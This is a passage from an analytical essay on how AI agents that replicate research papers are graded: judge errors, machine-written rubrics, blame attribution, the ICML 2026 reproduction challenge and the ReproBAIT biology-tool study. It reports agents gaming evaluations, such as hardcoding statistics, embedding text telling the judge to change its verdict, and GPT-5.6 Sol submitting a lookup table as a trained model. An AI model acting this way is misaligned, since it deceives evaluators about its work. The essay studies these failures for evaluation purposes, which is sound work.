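o3-mini's accuracy varied with the type of criterion. Its F1 score was 0.94 for result matches, 0.82 for execution and 0.72 for code development. The judge was therefore least reliable on the only criteria that Code-Dev uses. This makes sense, because checking a number against a table is easier than finding a subtle mistake by reading code.

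The effect of these errors on a score depends on their direction. Let q be the share of criteria that a submission really meets, a the share of unmet criteria that the judge wrongly accepts, and b the share of met criteria that it wrongly rejects. If all the criteria have equal weight, the expected score is:

score = q(1 − b) + (1 − q)a

A judge that is wrong 17% of the time in each direction pulls every score towards 50%:

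| True score | Reported score |
|---|---|
| 0% | 17.0% |
| 10% | 23.6% |
| 50% | 50.0% |
| 80% | 69.8% |
| 100% | 83.0% |

This judge would more than double the score of a poor replication, and a perfect replication would usually fall below a 90% threshold. A true difference of 70 points between two agents would shrink to about 46 points. The agents would still rank in the same order if the judge made the same kinds of mistakes with both.

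The judge's actual errors on PaperBench were less symmetrical than this. If the judge wrongly accepted 17% of unmet criteria, an agent that met none would score about 17%, yet GPT-4o averaged 4.1% and Gemini 2.0 Flash 3.2%. The judge must have correctly rejected nearly all the criteria that these weak agents failed to meet. It may make more mistakes with stronger agents, whose faulty code looks more plausible.

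Newer judges have similar trouble with code. Hu and colleagues checked 200 of GPT-5.5's verdicts by hand and agreed with about 87% of them. Most disagreements were about methods, where the judge had to decide whether the central mechanism was incomplete or missing.

Results from other kinds of grading differ on how much the choice of judge matters. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) reports that when models graded exam answers with an explicit rubric, the choice of judge explained only 0.2% of the variation in scores. Without the rubric, scores were higher and varied more between judges. But in *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay grading, two models that agreed equally well with human rankings differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000 on the same essays. Upgrading to a newer version of the same model shifted scores by up to 13% of the scale.

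The tasks probably explain much of the difference. An exam rubric contains the official answer, while grading an essay requires more judgment. Replication rubrics include both kinds of criteria. Checking whether a result matches the paper's is more like grading an exam answer, while checking whether a method is implemented correctly can be closer to grading an essay.

Changing the judge may shift all the scores without changing how the agents compare. In *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a test of building financial spreadsheets, a stronger judge gave lower scores than the standard one. Yet the gap between the two leading agents was 11.28 points with one judge and 11.58 with the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Scores from different judges are therefore hard to compare, even when each judge ranks the agents sensibly.

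One way to improve a judge is to let it investigate, as Falck and colleagues did by letting theirs explore the agent's whole workspace and rerun code. *AJ-Bench* (2026) found that judges with this kind of access did better on most of the task types it examined. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey that compares five such systems, reports less consistent gains elsewhere and calls for tests of how reliably these judges gather evidence.

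### Rubrics written by machines

Starace and colleagues spent several weeks on each PaperBench rubric and found that the models of the time couldn't write reliable ones. Later benchmarks have left more of this work to models. For SA-Bench, AI agents extracted the claims, and human reviewers rejected about 17% of them and revised many more. Some claims described a method that the paper had only cited, and others presented a published result as an instruction for writing the code.

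*Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a machine-written rubric affects the scores given to software repairs. Existing tests show whether each repair succeeded. An agent read the code and the problem description, then wrote a weighted list of yes/no criteria. A judge applied the list to each repair without running the code.

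Three separate rubrics were generated for each of 100 problems. On a scale from 0 to 1, the same repair's score differed by about 0.11 on average between rubrics. The variation between rubrics was about four times the variation from repeating the judgement with a fixed rubric. Running the judge several times with the same rubric would therefore miss most of the uncertainty.

They also graded the original developers' own repairs, which pass the tests. The median score was 0.88, so a 90% threshold would have rejected more than half of them. Some of these repairs may have had shortcomings, but others probably lost points for solving the problem in a way the rubric didn't cover. A replication could lose points for the same reason if it fills a gap in the paper differently than the original authors did. The effect may be smaller in PaperBench, where a typical rubric has hundreds of criteria, compared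 with a median of 10 in these rubrics.

### Submissions that exploit the judge

An agent can also raise its score by satisfying the judge without replicating the paper. For example, its program can match the published numbers by looking up stored answers in a table instead of using the method. PaperBench reduces this risk by hiding the rubric from the agent, and Falck and colleagues did the same while training Faraday. Even without seeing the rubric, an agent can still learn what the judge tends to reward.

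Wu and colleagues tested their grading system with deliberately faulty submissions. Some contained old results, some copied the output of one experiment into another, and some included text that instructed the judge to change its verdict. A few of the real attempts on PaperBenchX also depended on saved results or on information about the test that a valid experiment couldn't have used. Wu and colleagues don't report how often the judge agrees with human graders on ordinary submissions.

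Code can mislead a judge even if the agent didn't intend it to. Hu and colleagues sorted the claims that scored zero on SA-Bench by searching for keywords in the judge's explanations. In 41% of them, the code used names from the paper for something that didn't match it. A less careful judge might have given credit for the names alone. In another 16%, the code was a placeholder.

Other evidence shows agents behaving well. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes a manual review of all the code and model calls from two agent-run research projects. The reviewers found no hidden or misrepresented results, and the agents had dropped some attractive claims and reported negative findings instead. Two projects are too few to show how common exploitation is, and the agents may have had less to gain from it than on a benchmark.

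### The case for partial credit

Without partial credit, PaperBench would have shown almost no difference between models in 2025, although their code development scores ranged from 5% to 43%. A developer would have needed to see those differences to tell whether a new model was improving.

Gerek and colleagues provide stronger evidence that partial scores contain useful information. They ranked fifteen coding systems using only the repairs that had failed the tests, and the ranking nearly matched the one based on success rates (rank correlation 0.968). This suggests that better systems tend to fail less badly. Failed repairs that passed some of the required tests also scored higher on average than those that passed none (0.719 against 0.474).

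Partial scores were less reliable for individual repairs. About 18% of the failed repairs scored at least as high as the average successful one. Averaging scores over many attempts can therefore be a good way to compare agents, even when a single high score is weak evidence that an attempt worked.

The weights reflect expert judgment, because researchers who wrote the PaperBench papers helped write the rubrics, and they know better than most people which parts of their work matter. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of open research problems, gives some support for relying on experts. Scientists wrote its rubrics before seeing any AI-generated papers, and the rubrics covered most of the weaknesses the scientists later found. Agreement fell to about 69% for overall quality and impact, which are harder to break into separate criteria.

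Expert weights are only one reasonable choice. Starace and colleagues acknowledge that many different rubrics for the same paper would be equally valid. An author may also value an elegant implementation more than a replicator would if the replicator only wants to know whether the result is true.

### What a replication report should state

Four pieces of information would let readers see how much of a score depends on the grading:

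- **Scores for each type of criterion.** Code, execution and results need separate figures, along with their weights. A reader can then tell whether an average of 50% includes any recovered results. A Code-Dev score should appear under that name.
- **The full-reproduction rate.** This should come with the exact bar, the number of papers behind the percentage, and the treatment of refusals and missing submissions. If a small change in the bar would alter the rate substantially, the report should give both figures.
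- **The judge's error.** *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) recommends comparing verdicts with human labels and reporting false-accept and false-reject rates for each line of a checklist. Consistency between repeated verdicts isn't enough, because a judge can make the same mistake every time. The report should also name the judge's exact version, and say who or what wrote the rubric.
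- **Repeated runs.** Starace and colleagues recommend several runs per paper because their scores varied so much. PaperBenchX counts one outcome for each agent on each task. With 93 tasks, a full rate of 14% has a standard error of about 3.6 points, so GPT-6 Astra's lead of one paper over Fable 5.1 could easily disappear in a second run.

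## Whether a failed replication is the fault of the agent or the paper

Even a detailed score shows only which parts of a replication failed, and people can disagree about why. When a replication misses a reported number, those who think missing information is the main obstacle will tend to blame the paper, while those who think it is engineering and checking will tend to blame the agent. To find out who is right, an auditor has to trace individual failures to their causes.

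### Five causes of a missed number

| Cause | Evidence that would identify it |
|---|---|
| The agent made a coding error. | The code doesn't do what the agent intended, and fixing it recovers the number. |
| The agent ignored a stated detail. | The paper gives the detail, the agent's code does something else, and following the paper recovers the number. |
| The agent guessed an unstated choice wrongly. | The paper leaves the choice open, the authors' code settles it, and making the same choice recovers the number. |
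| The results differ by chance. | Repeated runs with different seeds produce a range that includes the published number. |
| The published result doesn't hold. | The authors' own code and data don't produce the number, or produce it only because of a mistake. |

An auditor who has the original code can start by running it several times with different seeds. If no run comes near the published number, the paper is probably at fault, although a change in software or hardware could have the same effect. If the code does produce the number, the auditor can list the differences between the agent's code and the original and remove them one at a time. When removing a difference reproduces the number, the auditor checks whether the paper stated that detail.

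This procedure can mislead if the differences interact, or if one of many changes reproduces the reported number by chance. Reproducing the number is stronger evidence if the change makes the agent's program match the original program.

Without the authors' code, an auditor can look for other people who had the same trouble. *ReproRepo* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses the problems people report on GitHub as evidence of what blocks reproduction. If several unrelated people get stuck at the same point, the paper or its code is more likely to be the cause. If several agents get stuck there, the evidence is weaker, because similar models may make the same mistake.

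Researchers can also rule out some causes of failure in advance by choosing papers carefully. Alizadeh and colleagues built their 221 tasks from studies that either reproduce fully with the available materials or demonstrably can't be reproduced because data are missing. If an agent fails on a study that reproduces, the materials aren't the cause.

### Rebuilding 48 papers that were known to reproduce

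*Read the Paper, Write the Code*, the social science test by Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, applies the same idea to agents that don't get the code. It uses 48 economics and political science papers whose results had already been confirmed to be reproducible from the original code and data by the Institute for Replication, which organises large-scale checks of published social science. A failed replication therefore can't be explained by published numbers that don't follow from the original code, although the papers' conclusions could still be wrong.

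A language model reads the paper and writes a description of the methods, including how the authors built their variables, which observations they dropped and which regressions they ran. Another step copies the layout of each results table and blanks out the numbers. The agent, which never sees the paper, gets the description, the blank tables and the original data, and writes a Python program to fill in each table.

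Kohler and colleagues withheld the results because agents in early versions often copied them. They also searched the logs for forbidden files and had a model look for statistics that an agent had typed in rather than computed. The model flagged 42 of 335 runs, but those runs had lower grades on average than the rest, so typed-in numbers probably didn't inflate the scores.

An ordinary program then compares each number with the original, cell by cell. The 222 tables contain 14,214 cells, of which 5,149 are regression coefficients, estimates of how one variable changes with another. Kohler and colleagues tested seven combinations of model and scaffold:

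| Agent | Coefficients with the right sign | Coefficients within 2% | Minutes per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, OpenCode | 91.2% | 43% | 35 |
| GPT-5.4, Codex CLI | 85.2% | 38% | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code | 84.9% | 34% | 19 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, Codex CLI | 85.1% | 32% | 12 |
| GLM-5, mini-SWE-agent | 80.1% | 30% | 24 |
| GLM-5, OpenCode | 79.2% | 23% | 24 |
| GPT-5.4, mini-SWE-agent | 78.0% | 21% | 8 |

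An agent that always guessed "positive" would get the sign right 68% of the time, so the sign results are less impressive than they look. The percentages also leave out the coefficients that the agent didn't produce, about 18% on average. Still, more than 80% of the best agent's coefficients fell within the original 95% confidence interval. Some of the largest misses were only differences in units, such as dollars in the paper and cents in the data.

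GPT-5.4 got about twice as many coefficients within 2% in OpenCode as in mini-SWE-agent. It worked from the same descriptions both times, so gaps in the papers can't explain the difference on their own. OpenCode may have prevented mistakes, or it may have helped the model fill the gaps. The OpenCode runs also cost more, $7.54 per paper against $1.11, but the extra effort may not be the main reason for the difference. Kohler and colleagues compared runs by the same agent on different papers, adjusting for each paper's difficulty, and found that runs with twice as much generated text scored only 0.10 points higher on a five-point scale.

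### How the study assigned blame

For tables that scored below a B, GPT-5.4 compared the agent's program with the original code and listed the divergences. It then traced each one through the paper and the extracted description to find where the information had gone wrong. There are four main categories:

- **Problems in the paper:** The paper omits or contradicts something in the authors' code.
- **Missing data:** The published files lack data that the analysis needs.
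- **Extraction errors:** The paper contains the detail, but the description given to the agent omits it or gets it wrong.
- **Agent errors:** The description is correct, but the agent doesn't follow it.

The audit found between 374 and 494 divergences per agent. Problems in the paper were the largest category, followed by agent errors. Missing data accounted for a substantial share and extraction errors for some. Less than a quarter had no clear cause. Kohler and colleagues show these shares in a bar chart without exact figures, but they give exact shares of agent error for a smaller sample of 334 divergences. GPT-5.4 attributed 32.6% of these to agent error.

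One paper didn't explain how its data coded political parties. Claude Code assumed Democrats were coded as 100, while GPT-5.4 in OpenCode correctly assumed 200. Another paper didn't say which version of a test statistic it used. Claude Code used the default from a Python library, but GPT-5.4 in OpenCode worked out the right version and implemented it by hand.

The audit counts a gap in a paper only when an agent fills it wrongly, so better agents have fewer such divergences on the same papers. Some of these divergences may also reflect an agent's failure to check its guess. If the party data included the politicians' names, Claude Code could have tested its guess by looking up a well-known Democrat.

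### How far to trust the blame

The shares depend heavily on which model does the judging. Kohler and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 assign causes to the same 334 divergences, and it blamed the agent more often:

| Agent | Agent error, GPT-5.4 as judge | Agent error, Claude as judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, OpenCode | 16.0% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code | 22.7% | 20.5% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, Codex CLI | 23.2% | 41.1% |
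| GLM-5, mini-SWE-agent | 35.9% | 53.8% |
| GPT-5.4, Codex CLI | 38.7% | 45.2% |
| GLM-5, OpenCode | 39.6% | 56.2% |
| GPT-5.4, mini-SWE-agent | 50.0% | 68.2% |
| All agents | 32.6% | 44.6% |

This could reverse the study's main finding about causes. With Claude as the judge, problems in the paper would have to account for more than 44.6% of divergences to remain the largest category, which would leave less than 11% for missing data, extraction errors and unexplained cases combined. The result for GPT-5.4 in OpenCode and for Claude Code is more secure, because both judges attributed less than a quarter of these agents' divergences to the agents themselves. Claude Code was the only agent to which Claude attributed fewer divergences than GPT-5.4 did, and the difference was one divergence out of 44.

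People also found it hard to assign blame. Members of the team checked 53 divergences from four papers and agreed that 49 were meaningful. They judged the assigned cause correct in 33 of the 49, wrong in 6 and uncertain in 10. They confirmed the cause in 11 of the 13 cases attributed to the agent, but in only 19 of the 29 attributed to the paper. When a second person checked 27 of the cases, the two checkers gave the same answer about the cause in only 13, mostly because one chose "unsure" more often.

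One table shows why the causes are hard to separate. Reproducing it required a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect works through an intermediate variable, and several agents replaced the original procedure with a simpler one. Claude Code and GPT-5.3 Codex made similar substitutions while working from the same description. The audit attributed Claude Code's substitution to the agent, for contradicting the description, but attributed Codex's to an omission in the paper.

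An auditor who can see the original code may also be too quick to blame the paper. Any difference that the paper doesn't mention can look like an omission, even if most economists would have made the right choice by default.

The extraction step creates another problem because the agents had only the description and couldn't go back to a footnote in the paper when a result looked odd. When Kohler and colleagues replaced the structured description with ordinary prose for ten papers, grades fell by about a third of a step. That is within the normal variation between runs, so the exact format may not matter much. The test doesn't show how the agents would have done with the full paper.

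The agents in the social science study also couldn't compare their results with the published ones. In RECLAIM, an agent has the number it must reach, so a large gap can be a sign of a wrong guess. The lack of this check probably made unstated choices a bigger obstacle in the social science study than they would be in most machine learning tests.

### Why machine learning is harder to audit

Most regressions give the same answer every time, apart from tiny rounding differences. If an agent uses the same data and formula as the paper, it should get the same coefficient, so a clear difference must have a cause in the data or the code. An auditor can usually test a suspected cause by changing one line and running the regression again.

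An agent's results can still vary from one run to another. When Kohler and colleagues repeated the task on 20 papers, between 25% and 32% of the coefficients differed between runs by more than 1.96 of the paper's standard errors. Most of the variation came from the agent making different choices, which an auditor could in principle find by comparing the programs.

With a neural network, two runs of an identical program can give noticeably different results. Suppose a paper reports an accuracy of 82.0% from one training run, and an agent's single run reaches 80.8%. Suppose also that accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The standard deviation of the difference between two runs is then:

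√(0.8² + 0.8²) ≈ 1.13 points

If results are normally distributed, an agent that has rebuilt everything correctly will still get a gap of at least 1.2 points about 29% of the time. If the paper omits the learning-rate schedule and a wrong guess lowers accuracy by 1.2 points on average, the observed gap of 1.2 points is only about 1.8 times as likely after a wrong guess as after a right one. The gap is therefore weak evidence of a mistake.

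More runs help, but only if the authors also made several:

| Runs averaged in the paper | Runs averaged by the agent | Probability of a gap of 1.2 points or more by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 29% |
| 1 | 5 | 17% |
| 1 | Very many | 13% |
| 5 | 5 | 2% |

If the paper reports a single run, more training runs by the agent can't remove the effect of luck from that result. Training ten times with each of two schedules could show that the schedule matters, but not which one the authors used. If the authors ran five seeds and reported the best, a perfect replication would score on average 0.93 points below the reported result.

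Chance may therefore explain some of the 76 RECLAIM runs that followed the right procedure but missed the target. A tolerance of 5% would cover the variation in this example, but not in a noisy reinforcement learning experiment.

Testing each possible cause can also be expensive. Removing ten differences one at a time, with five seeds each, would take 50 training runs. SAI, a company co-founded by computer scientist Chenhao Tan, audited papers from ICML 2026 by running their code. 机器之心's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026) puts the median cost of fully reproducing one of these papers at about $8,900, and the cost for 17 of them at more than $100,000.

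### Papers that can't be matched

Few machine learning papers have had the kind of independent check that the 48 social science papers passed, so when an agent fails to match a result, the published number may be wrong. Gundersen and colleagues mention an earlier attempt by human researchers to reproduce eight language-processing papers with open code and data, which succeeded only 25% of the time.

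SAI's audit covered all 168 papers that ICML 2026 selected for oral presentation. It reproduced more than 40% of a paper's claims for only 34 papers, and more than 80% for 8. Reports differ on how many papers these counts are drawn from. 机器之心 gives 105 completed reproductions, while *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (程, 2026) refers to 92 papers with at least five testable claims.

Many of the failures are weak evidence about whether the results are true. 程 lists missing files, broken software dependencies and four papers that relied on models no longer available, and stresses that failing to reproduce a paper doesn't prove fraud. But the audit also found direct contradictions. One paper's main selling point was that its method trained only 0.77% of a model's parameters, but in the released checkpoint 6.31% had been trained. An agent can't be blamed for that difference, because the checkpoint came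 from the authors themselves.

Discrepancies of this kind seem to be common. Iversen, Nasri and colleagues, in *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, had an agent compare papers with their code. The agent reported 609 discrepancies in 87 papers, mostly incomplete code or mismatches like those Baumgärtner and Gurevych collected. Eleven researchers reviewed 120 of these findings and judged 1.7% incorrect, and 10% either incorrect or trivial. This makes the discrepancies fairly credible, but a mismatch doesn't necessarily change a paper's result.

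Some manuscripts contain numbers labeled as placeholders rather than experimental results, and an agent could match these only by luck. Shah (2026), in *Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs*, found submissions to the ICLR 2027 conference with tables labeled as "simulated placeholder results" for the authors to replace. Others contained blanks or "TBD". Shah lists 20 submissions and ten preprints with problems of this kind, but doesn't claim to know whether the authors ran the experiments or meant to mislead anyone.

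Acceptance at a leading conference doesn't rule out a false result either. *Position: Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a “Refutations and Critiques” Track* (2025) cites several prominent papers that other researchers have publicly contested, including one that won an Outstanding Paper award at ICML 2022. In economics, *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research* (Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro, 2026) ran an LLM workflow on 4,452 published replication packages and flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices.

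### The ICML 2026 Open Reproductions challenge

In the summer of 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and the research site AlphaXiv ran a much larger test, inviting people to reproduce ICML papers with coding agents. *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* (Abid, August 2026) reports that 1,221 participants produced 6,816 logbooks covering 2,226 papers over 19 days. The papers contained 35,908 separate claims, or about 16 each.

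An automated judge read the logbooks and assigned the verdicts. It found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers, and 266 papers (12%) reproduced fully. Roughly 510 papers (23%) had at least one falsified or contested claim. Many other claims remained undecided because the authors hadn't released the necessary files or the participants had tested them only on a small scale.

Independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers. These are probably among the 510 or so papers with a falsified or contested claim. If so, teams disagreed on nearly half of the papers with an apparent failure. At least some of those failures must have come from the replication, or from teams testing the same claim in different ways.

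Some of the reported problems survived further checking, and Abid describes four:

- A theorem about robustness had a flaw.
- Counterexamples to a claim appeared only late, so short experiments had missed them.
- The loss function in a paper's theory differed from the one in its code.
- Padding tokens, which fill short inputs up to a standard length, had distorted an evaluation.

Organisers contacted authors about the findings, and by the time of the post, authors had confirmed several and begun corrections. People who reviewed other supposed falsifications found them to be wrong. Abid concludes that agents can help check the growing number of papers but still need people to spot flawed assumptions, interpret long-run behaviour and assess qualitative results.

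The confirmed problems, such as a flawed proof or a mismatched loss function, are visible in the paper or the code, so a reviewer can verify them without repeating the whole experiment. A lower accuracy score is much harder to interpret, because it could come from an error in the paper but also from a wrong setting, a smaller experiment or chance.

The participants didn't always test the claims properly. Hugging Face allowed a small or artificial experiment only when the real one was unavailable or infeasible, and required participants to label it. One logbook by JIghomena in *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge* concerns a benchmark for recommending AI agents to users. The experiment was to give Claude Haiku 4.5 five maths problems, four of which it solved. The logbook includes an estimate that this work earned five points for small-scale tests of the paper's claims, although the maths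 problems had almost nothing to do with those claims.

The prizes may have encouraged this kind of work. Participants could win $4,000 in computing credits, and logbooks could earn points for small-scale tests as well as verified claims. A commenter who had rebuilt the leaderboard told the runner-up, ProCreations, that the 58-point gap to first place had nothing to do with whether the papers held up. However, according to Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026*, the organisers checked the winning logbooks themselves.

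Even a careful replication may not clearly succeed or fail. algorise reproduced the main claim of a paper on Agora, a system that uses AI agents to find bugs in the protocols that keep networked computers in agreement, but the released files contained an outdated table of results from ablations, which are experiments that remove one part of a system at a time. An agent that compared its results with that table could have reported a failure even though its own work and the paper's main claim were both sound.

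It isn't clear how many of the challenge's roughly 510 papers with a falsified or contested claim have a real error. The confirmed cases show that agents can find mistakes that peer review missed, but others were disproved, so an agent's report of a failed replication needs checking too. Some evidence suggests that people should lead those checks. In an experiment on assessing the reproducibility of social science, *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (2026) found that researchers with AI assistants did better than AI-led teams, but no better than researchers without AI.

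## Whether agents do better when given more detail, and how much they remember

Auditors have to infer why a replication failed, and they often disagree. A more direct method is to give the agent more detail and see whether it does better. If the same agent then does much better at the same task, a lack of information was holding it back. If it improves only a little, it may have other weaknesses, or it may already have learned the details from its training data.

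### How ReproBAIT works

In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, published *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026), which tested agents on rebuilding three AI tools used in biology. In some attempts the agent received only the abstract of the paper describing the tool, and in others the whole paper with its supplementary material.

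The test has a security purpose. According to AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026), some developers publish only part of a tool's method to protect its commercial value or limit misuse. Holding back details offers little protection if an agent can rebuild the tool from the published part.

The three tools differ in age, openness and difficulty:

- **ProteinMPNN** dates from 2022 and proposes sequences for proteins of a given shape. Its code is public.
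- **CMD** is a label for a closed-source tool that designs molecules. Its developers have described it in a paper but haven't released the code.
- **RFdiffusion3** dates from 2025 and generates protein structures. Its code is public, and it is the most complex of the three.

Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-2.4T each made three attempts at every tool in both conditions, for 72 attempts in all. Each attempt could last up to 12 hours on one Nvidia A10G graphics processor. The agent had the training data but no web access except to software packages. It had to train its own model but could use any design.

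Muthupandiyan and colleagues scored each rebuilt tool on a separate machine, using data or requests that the agent hadn't seen. They chose one main measure per tool and compared the result with the released version:

fidelity = (score of the rebuilt tool / score of the released tool) × 100%

For ProteinMPNN, the measure is the share of positions at which the proposed sequence matches the natural one. The released tool matches at 50.9% of positions. A tool that guessed at random would match at about 5%, so it would still have a fidelity of about 10%.

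### What the full paper added

ProteinMPNN gives the clearest comparison:

| Agent | Abstract only: mean (range) | Full paper: mean (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 101.0% (99.4–102.5) | 109.5% (106.7–112.5) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 82.1% (79.5–84.5) | 90.5% (84.2–94.1) |
| Kimi K3 | 87.1% (84.5–89.3) | 92.0% (80.9–97.7) |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 67.9% (52.9–78.6) | 76.7% (68.9–82.4) |

All four agents did better on average with the full paper, and the overall mean rose from 84.5% to 92.2%. With so few runs, the true gain could plausibly be from about 2 to 13 points.

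The choice of agent mattered much more than the amount of detail. Claude and Qwen were about 33 points apart whether they had only the abstract or the full paper. Claude's worst run with only the abstract beat the other agents' best run with the full paper, 99.4% to 97.7%. This suggests that agents are limited mainly by their own abilities, unless Claude was relying on its memory of ProteinMPNN.

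The instructions for ProteinMPNN also differed, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of providing the paper. The version with the abstract described the task as a replication and barred the agent from looking for the original paper or anything derived from it. The version with the paper described the task as building a model, with the paper as context. These differences are probably minor.

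A bigger limitation is that the experiment measures how much agents gain from what a paper contains. It doesn't test whether missing information is the main obstacle, because agents in both conditions lacked the details that papers leave out, such as a learning-rate schedule. Those details could help agents a lot even if the full paper helps only a little.

CMD was too easy to show any benefit. The agents' averages fell between 99.2% and 101.6% of the published score, and even a perfect tool would have reached only 102.6%, because the published score was already 97.5% on the underlying measure. Having the full paper lowered the overall average by 1.1 points. Muthupandiyan and colleagues suggest that having the paper may sometimes lead agents to copy the original work too closely, even when they have much less time and computing power than its authors did.

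On RFdiffusion3, Kimi K3 scored zero in all six attempts. Claude scored 57.9%, 1.1% and 0.0% with the abstract, and 7.4%, 60.0% and 1.1% with the paper. Claude's scores varied too much between runs under identical conditions to show whether the paper helped. Nearly all the structures from its two best runs were of a single type, which may pass the scoring method more easily, while the released tool produces a natural mixture of types.

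Muthupandiyan and colleagues don't count any of the RFdiffusion3 attempts as a clear reproduction, but they are cautious about blaming the agents. When they ran the original training code for 12 hours, without adapting its settings to the smaller budget, it scored zero too. The task may not have been feasible in the time available.

They also ran a smaller experiment that changed the scaffold but kept the information the same. On ProteinMPNN, with one three-hour attempt per combination, Kimi K3 scored 71.9% with the full paper in the standard scaffold and 0.0% in Claude Code, probably because it had trouble calling the tools. Claude's and GPT-5.6 Sol's scores changed by at most 1.6 points in their own developers' scaffolds. The problem with tool calls apparently lowered Kimi's score far more than losing the paper did, although a single attempt is weak evidence of the size of the effect.

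### Matching a score without recovering the method

On RFdiffusion3, GPT-5.6 Sol submitted a lookup table instead of training a model to generate structures. Between 86% and 98% of the structures in each attempt were nearly identical to known ones. Its six attempts still had fidelities between 89.5% and 105.3%, far above those of the other agents.

These attempts cost an average of $4.58 each, compared with $54.28 for Claude's attempts at the same tool. If Muthupandiyan and colleagues had reported only the main score, the cheapest agent would have appeared best by a wide margin. They found the problem because they also compared the outputs with a database of known structures.

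An agent can also match a score legitimately without recovering the paper's method. Muthupandiyan and colleagues ran ProteinMPNN's official training code for 12 hours and got 89% of the released tool's score. An agent that reproduced that code exactly would presumably get about the same. Claude averaged 109.5% in the same time, so it almost certainly made different choices. Those choices may have suited the short training time better, or improved the one measure being scored at the expense of other qualities. Muthupandiyan and colleagues don't regard scores above 100% as evidence of a better tool overall.

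Many programs can produce the same number. Suppose a paper leaves ten yes-or-no choices open, and 2% of the 1,024 combinations give a result within a benchmark's tolerance. About 20 programs would then match the paper's result, and only one would be the program its authors used.

Matching a paper's result with a different method may be enough for someone who only wants a working tool. It is much less useful for checking the paper's claim, which is usually that a particular idea improved the result. Suppose a paper credits a new loss function with a three-point gain in accuracy, and an agent reaches the same accuracy with an ordinary loss function and longer training. A benchmark that grades only performance would count this as a success, although the agent never tested the new loss function. The agent's result might even suggest that the new function was unnecessary.

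*ReplicationBench*, an astrophysics benchmark, separately grades how faithfully an agent follows the original methods and whether its result is correct. A benchmark can also require an ablation of the paper's new idea. If the improvement disappears without that idea, the replication supports the paper's explanation as well as its reported result.

Some benchmarks reward agents for departing from the original. FrontierCS 2, from the University of California, Berkeley, takes the released code of 48 computer science papers and deletes the part that implements each paper's main contribution. The agent has five hours and no internet access to write a replacement that beats the deleted code. *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 passed 28 tasks, two Gemini 4 models passed 26 each, and GPT-6 Astra passed 22. These results show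 that agents can often improve on published code. They are little evidence of whether an agent can reconstruct the original work, since an exact copy of the deleted code presumably wouldn't pass.

Matching the original's behaviour is stronger evidence of a correct reproduction when there is more behaviour to match. In *MirrorCode* (O'Connell, 2026), agents rebuild entire programs without seeing the original source code. A conventional program should give a definite output for every input, so a rebuilt version that agrees with the original on thousands of varied inputs must do nearly the same thing. A paper's headline accuracy is a single number, so matching it rules out far fewer alternatives.

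### Signs of memorised code

Claude may have needed only the abstract partly because it had already learned about ProteinMPNN. The tool has been public since 2022, and the instructions named it and its authors. Muthupandiyan and colleagues couldn't inspect the models' training data, so they looked for signs of memory in two ways.

They first had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the record of each attempt and look for details that the agent hadn't received. The judge had to ignore standard techniques and mentions of the tool's name. It labeled an attempt as clear evidence only if the agent had accurately recalled several details that weren't obvious. It flagged 24 of the 72 attempts, 7 as clear and 17 as suggestive:

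| Tool | Clear | Suggestive | No evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProteinMPNN | 7 | 10 | 7 |
| RFdiffusion3 | 0 | 4 | 20 |
| CMD | 0 | 3 | 21 |

They then compared the agents' code with the original code. They counted only exact matches of at least 25 consecutive tokens (the words and symbols that make up a program), because developers often write the same short fragments independently. The overlap was highest when Claude attempted ProteinMPNN with only the abstract, averaging 6.3%. Kimi K3 averaged 2.7% with the full paper, and the overlap for RFdiffusion3 never exceeded 0.3%. They couldn't run this check on CMD because its code isn't public.

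Neither method shows how much memory improved the scores. An agent can remember that a design worked and write new code for it, leaving no exact matches. It can also remember code that has no effect on performance. The judge was weaker than the agents it assessed and may have missed some uses of memory or flagged others wrongly. It flagged more attempts with the full paper (14 of 36) than with the abstract (10 of 36), which suggests that it sometimes mistook details the agent had read in the paper for details it remembered.

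GPT-5.6 Sol's three attempts at ProteinMPNN with only the abstract showed no sign of memory on either test, but still averaged 82.1%. An agent can therefore probably get most of its score without remembering specific code. GPT-5.6 Sol also gained about as much from the full paper as Claude did, roughly 8.5 points. If Claude's memory had largely replaced the paper, Claude should have gained less. This is weak evidence, though, because there were only three runs per condition.

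### Keeping a test ahead of the training data

Contamination, the presence of a test's papers, code or answers in a model's training data, can raise a replication score and hide the effect of missing information. Suppose an agent that has never seen a paper would succeed 20 percentage points more often if given the details the paper omits. An agent that already remembers half of those details might gain only 10 points, even though the details are just as important to the replication. Researchers could then underestimate how much underspecification matters.

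PaperBench is particularly vulnerable to memorization, because its papers date from 2024 and newer models may have trained on them. Older benchmarks are still useful for comparing two scaffolds that run the same model, because the model's training data is the same in both cases. They are less reliable for comparing a 2024 model with a 2026 one.

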